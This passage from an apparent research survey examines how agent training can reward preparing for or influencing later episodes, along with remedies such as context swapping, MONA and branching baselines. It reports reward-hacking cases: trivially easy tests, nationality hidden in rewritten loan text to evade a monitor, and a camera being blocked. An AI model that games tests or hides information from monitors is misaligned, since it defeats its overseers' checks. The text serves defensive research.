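Snapshots usually don't capture anything outside the machine. *Belayer* (2026), which restores sandboxes after failures during training, covers files and running programs, but its guarantee excludes remote services the agent can write to and storage the sandbox shares with its host. *Planarian* (2026) saves remote state together with local state, but it can keep parallel branches separate on a remote service only if the service supports independent branches. An email account or a customer's live database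 probably doesn't, so the developer would have to replace it with a simulated copy or block access to it.

### Starting from states that the policy didn't choose

Some training needs later tasks to start from work in progress. A developer can avoid creating a cross-episode incentive by starting each task from a reference solution to the earlier tasks, so that nothing the agent writes reaches the next task.

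A developer without reference solutions can use recorded states if they are reproducible. Lei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *STATE2STATE*, trained agents in text-based household and science environments to reach states that random exploration had found. They kept a state as a target only if it appeared consistently when they replayed the recorded actions three times from the same initial setup. In training, the environment returned to that setup before each attempt. The same check would work for starting states. It isn't very strict, since a state that appears in 90% of replays would pass all three about 73% of the time. It also compares only what the agent can observe, so two directories could pass as identical while differing in an unopened file.

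The drawback is that agents never practice on their own earlier work, although Jin and colleagues' results suggest they have a lot to learn about working with code they wrote. A developer can provide this practice by saving directories that an earlier version of the policy produced and using them as fixed starting points, as Li and colleagues do. The current policy then learns to handle inherited mistakes but can't influence which directories it will inherit.

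### Rotating learners through environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping* for cases where the environment persists and several learners train in parallel. With N learners and N copies of the environment, each learner acts once in a copy and then moves on to the next. If N is larger than the number of steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round, so a learner that gives up reward to improve a copy doesn't receive the benefit.

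With swapping, cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma adds 1 point to a different learner's next reward, so the cooperator looks worse by comparison. In a population of ten, the cooperator loses ½ point and the other nine gain an average of 1/9 point each, leaving it about 0.61 points behind them.

Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of training without selection, and it also worked in the prediction test. When Q-learning agents swapped environments, none learned to cooperate most of the time. Swapping worked for a different reason here, since these agents had no competitors. An agent's last action no longer determined the state it found, which removed the correlation that made cooperation look good.

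There were exceptions when the population was small and selection was frequent. With ten learners and selection after every step, agents still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. Krueger and colleagues don't explain this. It could be chance, since selection in such a small group will often copy a learner that happened to inherit cooperation, whatever its own policy is.

In the news recommender, swapping had no significant effect on how fast or how much the users changed when the researchers selected networks by accuracy. Without selection, it mainly made learning harder. They believe the method doesn't suit that environment because the twenty user populations drift apart, and the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another. Repositories also drift apart, but a coding agent can read the one it is in, so this might matter less for language models.

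Swapping directories has no effect for a single policy trained on fresh samples, because every directory passes between identical copies of the policy. It could help when workers run different versions. In the earlier example with leaving rates of 90% and 10%, the pooled update favored leaving scripts because each version kept its own directory. If each worker took over a random directory, the push toward leaving scripts would drop from 1.35 to −0.25, the value for fresh samples. If the two versions strictly alternated, the push would be −1.85, because each would inherit what the other left.

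That overcorrection is a general risk of swapping, which puts a learner at a disadvantage for benefiting the next one, much as a group average does when rollouts share a directory. Swapping could therefore also reward a learner for harming the next one. For example, if selection responded to the difference between a learner's reward and the others' average, a learner in a population of ten would come out slightly ahead by giving up 1 point to reduce the next learner's reward by 10. The experiments don't test for this because the prisoner's dilemma doesn't include an option this destructive.

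### Stopping credit at the task boundary

When the environment has to persist, a developer can instead remove entries from the second list. For the return, this means summing rewards only to the end of each task. Agents will then stop leaving helper scripts when doing so lowers their reward on the current task, even if the developer would like to keep those scripts.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a method that stops crediting steps with later rewards without giving up all planning. It credits each step only with its own reward and an overseer's approval, a score for how useful the step looks for what comes next. The overseer must not base this score on what actually happened afterwards. The method aims to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs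 at least two steps to work.

The experiments compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, with both methods receiving the same rewards in each comparison. The first two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps per episode.

| Environment | Possible hack | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing ten tests, then code that passes them (10 training runs) | Write correct but very simple tests | Higher measured reward, worse code on held-out tests | Lower measured reward, better code on held-out tests |
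| Rewriting a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then deciding on it (5 runs) | Hide the nationality in the rewritten text | Scored higher than is possible without using nationality | Scored about as well as is possible without using it |
| Pushing a box into a hole that a camera watches | Block the camera and push in two boxes | Blocked the camera | Pushed in one box |

In the loan environment, an applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time, while nationality always did. A second model monitored the rewritten text and penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent and the MONA agent both learned to avoid the penalty almost completely, so the monitor alone couldn't distinguish them. Farquhar and colleagues distinguished them by changing only the nationality in each application. This greatly lowered the ordinary agent's score and hardly affected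 the MONA agent's. The ordinary agent had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities.

They also prove that an agent has an incentive to control some part of the world only if a causal path runs from its action, through that part, to something that counts as its reward. The two lists closely match the two halves of this path. For a helper script, the first covers the half from the action to a later rollout, and the second covers the half from there to the update. Cutting the credit breaks the second half. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, so it may learn to leave scripts that look more useful than they are.

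A developer could apply this to a chain of coding tasks by treating each task as one step. The agent would get ordinary credit within the task, and an overseer would read the finished directory and score how well it prepares for later work. If approval for a good helper script exceeded 1 point, the agent would keep writing scripts, but only the kind that the overseer recognizes as useful. SkillOS's judge works this way, but a learned value estimate doesn't, because it changes with the rewards from later rollouts.

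How much reward this method loses depends on the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues show that the method can find the best possible policy if the approval equals the future reward that the best policy would earn. If it equals the future reward an expert would earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Otherwise the agent will usually earn less than with ordinary training, because it won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. In the camera environment, noisier approval made the agent less reliable unless credit extended over more steps, but extending credit further made the hack more likely.

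The method doesn't prevent hacks that fit within one step. An agent could still write code that checks for the expected test inputs and returns the listed answers, and a step that covers many hours of software work leaves room for much longer plans. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, and no larger. They acknowledge that an agent without the incentive might still plan across steps, either by stumbling on such a plan or because of habits from elsewhere in training. In early 2025, they recommended against using the method on then-current systems because they thought developers could still monitor them.

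None of the three experiments had an environment that persisted between episodes. A fourth experiment came closer to a chain of tasks, but its results were inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was guaranteed the higher spending limit in half of them. Agents credited for the whole series could have taken turns winning at very low prices. They tried this and their rewards rose, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as agents credited for one auction at a time did. Farquhar and colleagues think problems with the training setup were the most likely cause. Krueger and colleagues' distinction between revealing an incentive and pursuing it applies here too, because a team that saw only the agents' behavior could wrongly conclude that crediting the whole series was harmless.

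### Baselines from rollouts that the action can't affect

The incentive that comes from the baseline is usually the easiest to remove. The developer only has to compare each rollout with others that its leftover state can't affect, and snapshots make this simple even when the starting directory is inherited from an earlier episode.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Branching Policy Optimization*, save the sandbox at points during a rollout where the policy is most uncertain about what to do next. From each point they restore several copies, called siblings, which act separately until the end. With K siblings whose later rewards are $G_1$ to $G_K$, the advantage of sibling k is

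$$\hat{A}_k = G_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} G_j$$

The siblings choose their actions independently from the same state, so sibling k's actions cannot change the average of the others. He and colleagues use this to prove that the advantage at a branch point is correct on average. They assume that a restored sandbox behaves exactly like the original, which again excludes most live services.

If the siblings start from a directory that already contains a helper script, the script's 10 points cancel, as they did for the group that started from one snapshot. A sibling that writes another script therefore gets an advantage of −1, which is only the reward it loses by writing the script.

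The method may also improve training. On real software bugs, a 7-billion-parameter model resolved 29.8% after training with it and 24.0% after training with GRPO. In the simulated store, success rose from 62.1% to 67.8%. A version that used the same number of rollouts without branching reached only 62.4%, so extra data doesn't explain the gain. Saving a software sandbox took 1.9 seconds, which added about 4% to rollout time. These results come from one group, with three runs per setting, and they measure skill, not incentives.

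Yan and colleagues also found that it helps to compare runs that start from the same memory. Compared with GRPO alone, rerunning single sessions from one saved memory raised their score from 46.6 to 49.7 and lowered the share of necessary evidence missing from memory from 10.2% to 6.7%. The score measures how closely a model's answers, based on the agent's memory, match the reference answers.

### What removing the incentive gives up

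Developers usually credit earlier tasks with later rewards because they want agents to prepare for later work. Such preparation is most of a memory agent's job, and an agent rewarded only for its current session would have no incentive to preserve facts for later ones. Removing this credit would also lose part of the gains that Ouyang and colleagues report for SkillOS.

It is hard to say how large the loss would be. Yan and colleagues raised their answer score from 30.6 to 49.7 by training the memory builder while keeping the model that answers the questions fixed. But their main ablations remove the session reruns and the gradual lengthening of conversations and keep the reward based on the final memory, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain came from credit across sessions. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiments, removing credit for later episodes hardly affected the bandit agent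 but lowered the Frozen Lake agent's score by over a third. A team could run the same comparison on its own tasks before deciding that it needs the credit.

### Training only the curator

One compromise is to train a curator with credit across tasks and keep the acting model frozen, as SkillOS does. Yan and colleagues use a similar setup. The incentive to prepare for later tasks then affects only the curator, which edits a store of text, and not the model that runs commands. People can read the curator's edits before the acting model uses them, which is harder to do with everything a coding agent might leave in a file system.

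Freezing the acting model doesn't remove the curator's incentive to influence it. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained only the model that rewrites applications. They computed its approval by passing the rewritten text to a frozen decision-maker and scoring the decision. The trained model soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of its text, and the frozen model responded to it. Similarly, if the executor scores better when a curator's note steers it toward the cases that the tests happen to check, training will favor such notes, even if each one reads like ordinary advice.

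Several checks could reduce this risk. An overseer could approve notes before knowing how the later tasks went. The developer could also test the notes with an executor that the curator never trained with. Xiong and Tan's curators did worse with unfamiliar executors, which could reflect harmless adaptation to one model's weaknesses or signals that only that model picks up. The developer could change only a suspicious phrase in a note, as Farquhar and colleagues did with nationality, which would help distinguish the two.

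The acting model also needs to learn to use the notes. A developer can train it separately on notes from a frozen curator and credit it only with its own result, as in *CoReMem*. The two models can take turns training this way, as long as they have separate weights. Developers may face pressure to merge them. Yan and colleagues' memory builder has one role that extracts facts and another that edits the memory, and it scored 49.7 when the roles shared weights and 44.3 when they didn't. Merging the curator and the acting model would save compute and might bring a similar gain, but it would also put the incentive to prepare for later tasks into the model that runs the commands.
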